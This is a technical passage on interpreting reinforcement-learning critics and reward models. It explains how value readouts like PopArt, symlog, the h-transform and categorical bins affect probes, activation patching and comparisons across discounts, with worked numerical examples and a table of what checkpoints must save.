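The same distinction exists in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a set of interpretability tools built around the weight vector of a single-output reward model. One of the models tested, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs whose mix depends on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. For overall analyses, the library uses the average of the 19 weight vectors. Averaging the bins' weight vectors would work poorly for a categorical critic, because the average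 ignores which bins represent high returns.

Gradients can also vanish at the edge of the range. If C51 puts all its probability on the top atom, V equals that atom's position and every pᵢ(bᵢ − V) is zero, so the gradient map is blank when the critic's value estimate is at its maximum.

### What a probe's fit depends on

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses r² to measure how well a probe fits, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. Shifting or rescaling the target by a constant doesn't change r², so an ordinary linear probe fits PopArt's raw output and its value equally well at any one checkpoint.

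This can fail if the fitting procedure penalizes large weights, as it does in the AlphaZero study. If the targets are 100 times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000 but the study's penalty grows only by a factor of 100, so the same penalty strength restrains the probe less. The study used a separately chosen penalty strength for each concept, which largely avoids the problem.

Curved transforms change r² itself. A plain symlog critic's raw output is a linear function of its last hidden layer, so a linear probe there can predict it perfectly. Suppose the raw outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 7. The best straight-line prediction of the value from the raw output then has an r² of only 0.61. For the h-transform with raw outputs between 0 and 31.6, r² would be about 0.95. Someone could conclude that the network "doesn't represent value linearly" when the only nonlinearity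 is in the readout. (The probe may do better if other features in the layer help.)

The gap depends on the states in the sample. If the symlog outputs all lie between 6.5 and 7, as they might in a continuing task with a large offset, the curve is nearly straight over that range and r² exceeds 0.99. When values vary widely, the score of a probe for the value also depends mostly on the few states with the highest values, while the score of a probe for the raw symlog output gives similar weight to similar percentage errors.

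One solution is to give the probe the same final function as the critic. AlphaZero's value output passes through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1. The AlphaZero study therefore applies tanh to its linear prediction too when it predicts this output from chess concepts such as material.

Another option is to score only the ranking. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) train probes to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer will be correct. They score the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Applying an increasing transform to the predictions doesn't change the AUC, but discounting can, because with γ below 1 a long answer gets a lower value than a short one with the same chance of success.

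Xu and colleagues train a second kind of probe to predict changes in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next, and keep only changes larger than 0.3. That threshold makes sense because their reward is 0 or 1. If the output were rescaled, the same threshold would select different examples.

### PopArt's weights across checkpoints

Each time PopArt updates its statistics, it multiplies the last layer's weights by the old σ divided by the new one. If σ doubles from 10 to 20, a weight vector of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.25. The critic's unnormalized output remains equally sensitive to the features, because σ times the length is 5 both times. Someone comparing only the two lengths could wrongly conclude that this sensitivity had halved.

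The correction by van Hasselt and colleagues does not change the hidden features, so a probe that predicts the value or an enemy's position from those features works equally well before and after a statistics update. A probe trained to predict the raw output would need a new slope and intercept after the update.

Gradient descent also changes the hidden features between checkpoints. If the features double in size, the weights can halve without changing the critic's sensitivity. Comparing weights across checkpoints therefore requires multiplying them by σ, but that isn't always enough.

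### What a patch is worth

Suppose a patch raises a plain symlog critic's raw output by 0.1. If the output was 2, the value rises from 6.4 to 7.2, a gain of about 0.8. If the output was 7, the value rises from about 1,096 to 1,211, a gain of about 115. An average patching effect of 0.1 over many states could therefore correspond to a small or a very large effect in return units. The safest method is to decode the outputs with and without the patch and subtract. The factors in the table are good approximations only for small changes.

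Language-model researchers face a similar choice between logits and probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. The choice can also change which parts of a network seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which the last token of a sentence's subject seemed more important when the effect of patching was measured by probability than by the difference between logits.

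With a curved readout, two parts of the critic can have independent effects on one scale and appear to interact on another. Suppose two patches each raise a symlog output of 2 by 1, and together they raise it by 2. On the raw output, their effects add up. In return units, each patch alone raises the value by 12.7, but together they raise it by 47.2, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

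The tools can disagree even when the units are correct. In the two reward models he tested, Nadaf ranked 64 components by their direct contribution to the score and by the effect of patching them. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. These figures come from only one pair of answers per category, but the scale of the output can't explain the disagreement because the ranks are compared within each model.

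### What published studies say about scale

Few interpretability studies of critics say whether they analysed the raw output or a decoded value. This matters less for most of the critics described here, because their outputs have a narrow range or the agent appears to use no target transform. Poupart describes the chess network's value output as a win probability. Patching studies of Leela avoid the issue by measuring effects on moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), for example, measures changes in a move's log odds. Nadaf is unusually clear about units, noting that the two reward models' scores differ in scale by a factor of about 100 and reporting each model's effects in its own units.

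Hilton and colleagues studied a PPO agent in CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching a coin. They give the discount as 0.999 and report the critic's output as a time-discounted probability of success, in percent. They don't give the size of the bonus or say whether they rescaled the rewards during training, so a reader who runs the published network can't tell from the article how to convert its output to a percentage.

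Discounting affects the value even on this scale. A certain success has a value of 95% if it is 51 steps away and 98% if it is 20 steps away. In one episode, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a background shape for a coin. The jump may reflect a shorter estimated distance to the coin rather than a higher estimated chance of success. The paper's strongest test doesn't depend on the output's scale. Editing the network's weights to remove its response to buzzsaws raised the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%.

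In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. They report γ = 0.99 and list no value or reward normalization among their training settings.

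Most of their tests change one detail of a state and check whether the critic ranks the versions as expected. For example, a state with a diamond and an iron pickaxe should be worth more than the same state with one or both removed. This held in 95.6% of 3,483 states. PopArt, the h-transform and symlog preserve such rankings, so this test would give the same result on the critic's raw outputs.

Another of their findings would be harder to transfer to PopArt. In about 72% of the cases in which the agent walked into lava, the critic's value just before was negative. The h-transform and symlog preserve the value's sign, but PopArt's raw output is negative whenever the value is below the mean μ, even if the agent expects plenty of reward.

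They also tested whether nearby water adds more value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health than when it isn't. The test compares differences in value, and a nonlinear transform can change which difference is larger. Suppose water raises the value from 1 to 3 for a thirsty agent and from 9 to 12 for one that isn't thirsty. The gains are 2 and 3 in return units, but 0.69 and 0.26 under symlog, so the critic would pass the test on its raw output but fail it once that output is converted back to return units.

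Naderi and colleagues also observed that the value starts high and falls to near zero during an episode, which they interpret as evidence that the critic has learned that the game's rewards are finite. Discounting could also explain part of this pattern. In their example, the agent has nearly all the achievements except the diamond by step 300 and finds the diamond at step 610. Even if that were certain at step 300, the diamond would add only 0.04 to the value at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.73 at γ = 0.999. They have stronger evidence from an experiment that swapped inventories between early and late states and left everything else unchanged. The late inventory lowered the value in both states in 89% of pairs, so the critic uses the inventory to estimate how much reward is left within its horizon.

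## Comparing critics across agents and discounts, step by step

Two critics can give different values because their agents learned from different rewards, because the critics need different readouts, or because the discounts differ. They can also differ because one agent really does expect a better future, which is usually what people want to know. The other differences have to go first, in this order:

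1. Find out which reward each agent learned from and how much time one step of its discount covers.
2. Apply each critic's own readout, with the constants saved from the same checkpoint.
3. Check that the value isn't stuck at the edge of the critic's range.
4. Run each agent and compare its critic's values with the returns it actually gets.
5. In a continuing task, estimate each agent's average reward from the same runs and subtract the offset.
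6. Compare what is left.

### A worked example

Three critics evaluate state A of the three-state loop. The first uses PopArt at γ = 0.9, with μ = 10 and σ = 0.859, and its raw output is 1.25. The second uses the h-transform with ε = 0.001 at γ = 0.99 and outputs 9.20. The third uses plain symlog, also at γ = 0.99, and outputs 4.625. Going by the raw outputs, the second critic's estimate is about seven times the first's and twice the third's.

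All three learned from the loop's own rewards and none has a limited range, so steps 1 and 3 change nothing here. The readouts give

10 + 0.859 × 1.25 = 11.07

h⁻¹(9.20) = 100.99

symexp(4.625) = 101.00

The discounted rewards from A sum to 11.07 at γ = 0.9 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99, so all three critics pass step 4. The average reward is 1, so the offset is 10 for the first critic and 100 for the other two.

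| Critic | Raw output | Decoded value | Offset | Centred value | True centred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt, γ = 0.9 | 1.25 | 11.07 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| h-transform, γ = 0.99 | 9.20 | 100.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Plain symlog, γ = 0.99 | 4.625 | 101.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The critics all estimate that A is worth about 1 more than an average state. The small errors in the last two rows come entirely from rounding the raw outputs to the digits shown.

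### The reward and the length of a step

Action repeat changes the units of a value, as clipping and scaling do. Most Atari agents choose an action once every four frames, and the environment repeats it in between. A discount of 0.99 per decision is then 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, per frame. The horizon of 100 decisions covers 400 frames, about 6.7 seconds of play. An agent with the same discount setting that chooses a new action every frame has a horizon of only 1.7 seconds.

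Suppose a game gives 1 point per frame. If the first agent's code adds up the rewards of the four frames, its critic's value is 4/(1−0.99) = 400, while the second agent's is 100. If the code also clips the sum to 1, both values happen to be 100. *Return-based Scaling* also warns that changing the time resolution generally calls for a different scale, even when the total reward stays the same.

A critic's values also depend on the rules for ending an episode. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) ended their Atari agents' training episodes at each lost life, so their critics' values would differ from those of a critic trained on episodes that continue after a lost life, even if the agents played identically.

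### Checking the readout against sampled returns

Most mistakes in the first three steps show up when you plot sampled returns against decoded values for many states. If the readout is right and the critic is accurate, the points lie around a line through zero with slope 1. A different slope suggests a missing scale factor, such as PopArt's σ or the S of PPO's reward scaling. A constant shift suggests a missing μ, or an offset the critic hasn't finished learning. A curve suggests the wrong inverse, for example the wrong ε. If the decoded values stop at some maximum while the returns keep rising, the critic is saturated. If the decoded values are too low mainly where large rewards are rare, the likely cause is the Jensen gap.

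The sampled returns must use the training reward and discount, and must come from the policy that the critic evaluates. A Q-learning critic predicts the return if the agent always takes its best action, so random exploration should be off.

*Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of check for a network that takes γ as an input, so it can predict returns at any discount. The paper simulated 2,000 continuations from each state in one episode of the Atari game Centipede. For the independent rewards used earlier to show how the spread of returns grows, averaging 2,000 returns leaves a standard error of 0.16 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.999. That is easily precise enough to catch a wrong ε, but not to measure a centred value of 1 at the longer horizon. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 5,000 continuations at γ = 0.99 and 50,000 at γ = 0.999.

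Each continuation also has to be long enough. With a steady reward of 1, the same precision of 0.1 requires about 690 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 9,200 at γ = 0.999.

### Estimating the offset

The average reward should come from running the agent, not from stored training data, which other policies may have collected. In an example from Naik and colleagues with seven states in a row, the policy of interest earns 0.25 per step, but the simple running estimate settled at around 0.5 when they learned from the data of a policy that went right more often. At γ = 0.99, subtracting an offset based on that estimate would make every centred value 25 too low.

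Even with the right policy, the estimate of the average reward has to be very precise, because dividing it by 1−γ magnifies its error. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over a million steps gives a standard error of about 0.001. The resulting error in every centred value is about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and about 1 at γ = 0.999.

You can often avoid the problem by comparing differences between states, such as the gap between A and B in the loop, because the offset cancels.

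Centring hides differences in average reward between agents. An agent that earns 2 on every step and one that earns 1 on every step both have a centred value of 0 everywhere, although the first earns twice as much. Any comparison of agents therefore needs the average reward alongside the centred values.

### How decoding magnifies errors

Decoding multiplies a small error in the raw output by the slope of the readout. The table shows what an error of 0.01 becomes for state A, using PopArt's σ of 0.82 from the noiseless loop.

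| Scheme | Error at γ = 0.99 (value 101) | Error at γ = 0.999 (value 1,001) |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| h-transform, ε = 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plain symlog | 1.0 | 10 |

The centred value of A is about 1 in both columns. Under symlog, an output error of 0.01 becomes an error as large as the whole centred value at γ = 0.99 and ten times that value at γ = 0.999. PopArt looks best partly because the loop has no noise. In the earlier example with noisy rewards and full returns as targets, σ was 14.2 at γ = 0.99, so the same output error would become 0.14.

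Categorical critics magnify errors in their probabilities instead. In the 2025 version of DreamerV3, putting 0.01 of the probability in the neighbouring bin by mistake changes the value by about 0.17 when the value is near 101 and by 1.5 when it is near 1,001.

Rounding alone can produce errors of this size. Much training code uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 4.6, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.031 apart, so rounding can shift a raw symlog output by 0.016 and the decoded value by 1.6. Rounding an h-transform output near 9.2 can shift the decoded value by about 0.6. Rounding after decoding also loses detail, since bfloat16 numbers near 101 are 0.5 apart. Anyone who plans to study centred values should compute the raw outputs, and store the decoded ones, with at least 32 bits.

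### Why decoding can't undo the discount

Suppose one state leads to a reward of 1 on the next step, and another leads to a reward of 2 ten steps after that. At γ = 0.9, the states are worth 1 and 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the first is better. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 1 and 1.81, so the second is better. The order reverses, so no positive scaling, shift or other increasing function can turn the values of the γ = 0.9 critic into those of the γ = 0.99 critic.

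Changing the delayed reward in the example from 2 to 2.87 rules out every other function as well. Both states are then worth 1 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 they are worth 1 and 2.59. A conversion that uses only the value gives the same answer for both states, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

The value is a single number and doesn't record when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. At γ = 0.95, the two choices are worth 3.26 and 3.52. These numbers don't show that the first choice gives a single late reward and the second a series of earlier ones.

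Converting a value to another discount therefore takes information about the states that follow. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, derive an equation for the gap between the values of one policy at two discounts. The gap obeys the same kind of equation as an ordinary value, except that the short-horizon value of the next state, multiplied by the difference between the discounts, takes the place of the reward. Writing the equation out step by step gives

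long(s) = short(s) + (γ_long − γ_short) × [short(s₁) + γ_long short(s₂) + γ_long² short(s₃) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states after s, and the sum is an average over possible futures. For state A, going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99, the bracket is 999.3, and 11.07 + 0.09 × 999.3 = 101.01, which is correct.

This works, but it requires running the agent and recording its critic's output at every state it visits. It also magnifies errors, so if every short-horizon value is too high by 1, the converted value is too high by 10. The result is the value of the same behaviour at a longer horizon, but an agent trained at γ = 0.99 might behave differently.

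*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) approximates the long-horizon value by adding a series of corrections to the short-horizon value. Each correction uses the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy. The approximation improves with each correction, but a large change in discount needs many of them. With a reward of 1 per step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value from 10 to 100. The first correction brings the estimate to 19, the second brings it to 27.1, and it takes six to get past 50.

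### Multiplying by 1−γ

Multiplying every value by 1−γ turns the offset into the average reward, so a steady reward of 1 gives a value of 1 at any discount. But it also shrinks the differences between states, which may not have grown with the horizon.

The next table compares the loop with a test signal from Sherstan and colleagues, a square wave that repeats every 100 steps. Here the wave is 1 for 50 steps and −1 for the next 50, and its value peaks at the start of the positive half.

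| γ | Loop, A × (1−γ) | Loop, (A minus B) × (1−γ) | Wave, peak value | Wave, peak × (1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.020 | 24.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 25.0 | 0.025 |

For the loop, multiplying by 1−γ makes the overall levels comparable, but it also makes the gap between A and B look a hundred times smaller at the longest horizon. The wave's average is 0 and its peak value grows only 2.5-fold over the whole table, so the same multiplication corrects for much more growth than there is.

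*Return-based Scaling* makes a similar objection to dividing returns by the horizon during training. The largest possible error grows in proportion to the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller, so dividing by the horizon often scales returns down too much.

The results of Sherstan and colleagues fit this objection. They used the factor 1−γ to stop long horizons from dominating the training of the shared network. On the square wave, this made predictions more accurate at short horizons but less accurate at long ones, probably because it gave the long ones too little weight. Their paper describes two ways to apply the factor. The network can learn scaled returns, which the readout divides by 1−γ, or it can output values in return units, with only the training loss scaled. Someone loading such a network has to find out which method the code uses.

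Centring works well for the loop but badly for the square wave. The wave's offset is 0, so centring leaves its peak at 9.9 for γ = 0.9 and 24.6 for γ = 0.99. Centred values are comparable across discounts only if both horizons are much longer than the time over which states differ in their rewards. The loop's three steps are short compared with a horizon of 10, but the wave's 100 steps are not.

### Comparing rankings or actions instead

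Rankings look safer to compare than values because, for a critic with a single output, every increasing readout preserves them. Two critics trained on the same task at the same discount can be compared by ranking without decoding their outputs. Changing the discount can change the rankings themselves, and not always in one direction.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in sequence. With discount factor γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. The agent should therefore go right when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and left when it is lower or higher. Critics at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 would both prefer the left branch, while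 a critic at γ = 0.5 would prefer the right.

Two critics can also rank the same option first but value the others differently. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end. At each step the agent risks dying, and this risk is constant within an episode but varies between episodes. Averaged over these risks, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + 0.05t) of its size, which is known as hyperbolic discounting. An ordinary critic with γ = 0.975 ranks the right path first but misjudges the others. By these formulas, the 81-step path is worth 1.78 and the 4-step path 1.67 under hyperbolic discounting, but at γ = 0.975 they are worth 1.16 and 1.81. If the best path were closed, an agent using this critic could choose the wrong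 alternative.

The offset cancels in differences between actions in the same state, often called advantages. Advantages also transfer well across discounts when the consequences are over quickly. An action that forfeits an immediate reward of 1 and changes nothing else lowers the return by 1 at every discount. When consequences are delayed, advantages don't transfer well either. In the example of 1 now or 2 later, taking the early reward is better by 0.30 at γ = 0.9 and worse by 0.81 at γ = 0.99.

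### Sampling returns at a common discount

The most reliable way to tell which agent does better from a given state is to compare the returns they actually earn. This means running both agents from that state, recording the original rewards before any clipping or scaling, and summing them with the same per-frame discount. The same recordings can be used to compute returns at other discounts, and several are worth trying because the better agent may change with the discount, as the fork example shows. This method doesn't use the critics, so it works even when a critic is saturated or its constants have been lost.

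Sampled returns measure what the agents achieve, though, not what their critics predict. To compare the critics' accuracy, we can compute returns with each agent's own reward and discount, then compare each critic's error relative to the spread of those returns. An error of 5 is small if returns vary by 200, as they might at γ = 0.999, but large if they vary by 2, as they might at γ = 0.9.

The main drawback is that the number of continuations needed rises steeply with the horizon. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which a real robot doesn't have.

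### Critics trained at several discounts

Some agents already have critics at several discounts, and two such agents are easier to compare if they have a discount in common. These agents also provide evidence about how much information a set of values adds to a single value.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, show that the values of one state at many discounts are a transform of the expected rewards at each future step, and that this transform can be inverted. A simple case shows why. If a state leads to a single reward of unknown size and delay, and is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, then

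delay = ln(0.70/1.81)/ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 10

and the size must be 2. With more rewards, recovering the schedule takes more discounts, and small errors in the values can cause large errors in the result. Masset and colleagues therefore use a regularized decoder, which limits how strongly it reacts to such errors. Their paper is mainly about dopamine neurons in mice, which appear to discount future rewards at different rates, but the mathematics applies to any critic. Once the expected rewards are known, computing the value at another discount is a simple sum.

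Towers and colleagues get the schedule directly by retraining Atari agents to output the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later. The retrained agents performed about as well as the originals. With such a schedule, re-discounting the drone's two options from γ = 0.95 to 0.99 gives 3.84 and 3.90. The number for later rewards can't be converted to a new discount, and it makes up 74% of the value when the reward is steady, γ = 0.99 and N = 30. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits values by time in a similar way and can also separate different kinds of reward.

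All of these conversions assume that the values describe one policy, which is often false in agents with several discounts. In Atari, Che and colleagues train four critics with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps, and each critic builds its targets from the action to which it gives the highest value. The four critics therefore describe four different policies, and only the last critic's policy plays the game. In their robot experiments, one actor supplies the actions for all four critics, so the differences between their values reflect the discounts and the critics' errors. Running the last critic also requires running the other three, because each network after the first adds the previous network's internal features to its own.

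The growth in scale that makes values hard to compare is also the reason for using separate networks. Che and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which several critics share a feature and each critic's correct value is R/(1−γ). In this model, the critic with the longest horizon dominates the updates to the feature. With their Atari settings, the largest stable step size is 11.6 times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9. Their agent beat the single-critic baseline on 40 of 57 Atari games. Its mean final score was 1.06, where 1 is human performance, while a version with four outputs on one shared network and the same total number of parameters scored 1.03. The practical advantage of separating the networks therefore seems modest.

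Fedus and colleagues use a shared network with one head per discount. A weighted sum of the heads gives the value under hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbola is a weighted average of the curves γᵗ. If the heads had a nonlinear readout, their outputs would need decoding before being summed, as in Agent57. The agent that acted on the weighted sum beat the baseline on 14 of 19 Atari games. An agent that learned all the heads but acted on only one did nearly as well, so the benefit seems to come from learning several horizons rather than from hyperbolic discounting. A saved network from that second kind of agent can contain heads that were never used to choose actions.

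Romoff and colleagues train the differences between the values at neighbouring discounts as separate outputs. To get the value at a given discount, the reader has to add up all the outputs up to that discount. They plot the outputs over single Atari episodes, and the long-horizon ones start to fall well before the agent loses a life, while the shortest follows immediate events. The plots are a nice demonstration of what a single value hides, though they come from a couple of episodes. Training this way raised scores in several games with frequent rewards, but in Zaxxon one version scored 396, compared with 7,366 for ordinary PPO.

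The mixture that Samiei and colleagues propose is probably the hardest critic to compare. It combines values at ten discounts, with weights that depend on the state. If most of the weight is on γ = 0.9 in one state and on γ = 0.99 in another, a steady reward of 1 is worth about 10 in the first and about 100 in the second. So even within one critic, we can compare the values of two states only if we know the weights. The ten separate values are easier to interpret, but they too can be compared only if they come from the same policy.

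### What to save and what is lost

For every scheme in the table, a usable checkpoint also needs the discount, the number of frames per decision, the rules for ending an episode and any changes to the rewards. None of the decoding steps changes the discount.

| Scheme | What else to save | How to decode | What is irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | Clipping limits | Nothing to undo | The size of the clipped rewards |
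| PPO reward scaling | S, the γ used to compute it, clipping limits | Multiply by S | Anything the clipping removed, and exact units if S was still changing |
| PopArt | μ and σ for each output at that checkpoint | Multiply by σ, add μ | Nothing |
| Return-based scaling | Nothing | The raw output is the value | Nothing |
| h-transform, single output (R2D2) | ε | Apply h⁻¹ | The expected return, if returns are random |
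| MuZero on Atari | ε and the bin positions | Average the bins, then apply h⁻¹ | Returns beyond about ±58,700, and the Jensen gap that bootstrapping has built into the targets |
| Plain symlog | Nothing | Apply symexp | The expected return, if returns are random |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Bin positions | Average the bins, then apply symexp | The Jensen gap that bootstrapping has built into the targets |
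| DreamerV3, 2025 | Bin positions | Average the bins | Nothing in practice |
| C51 | Bin positions | Average the bins | Returns outside the range |
| QR-DQN | Nothing | Average the outputs | Returns too rare for the number of quantiles |
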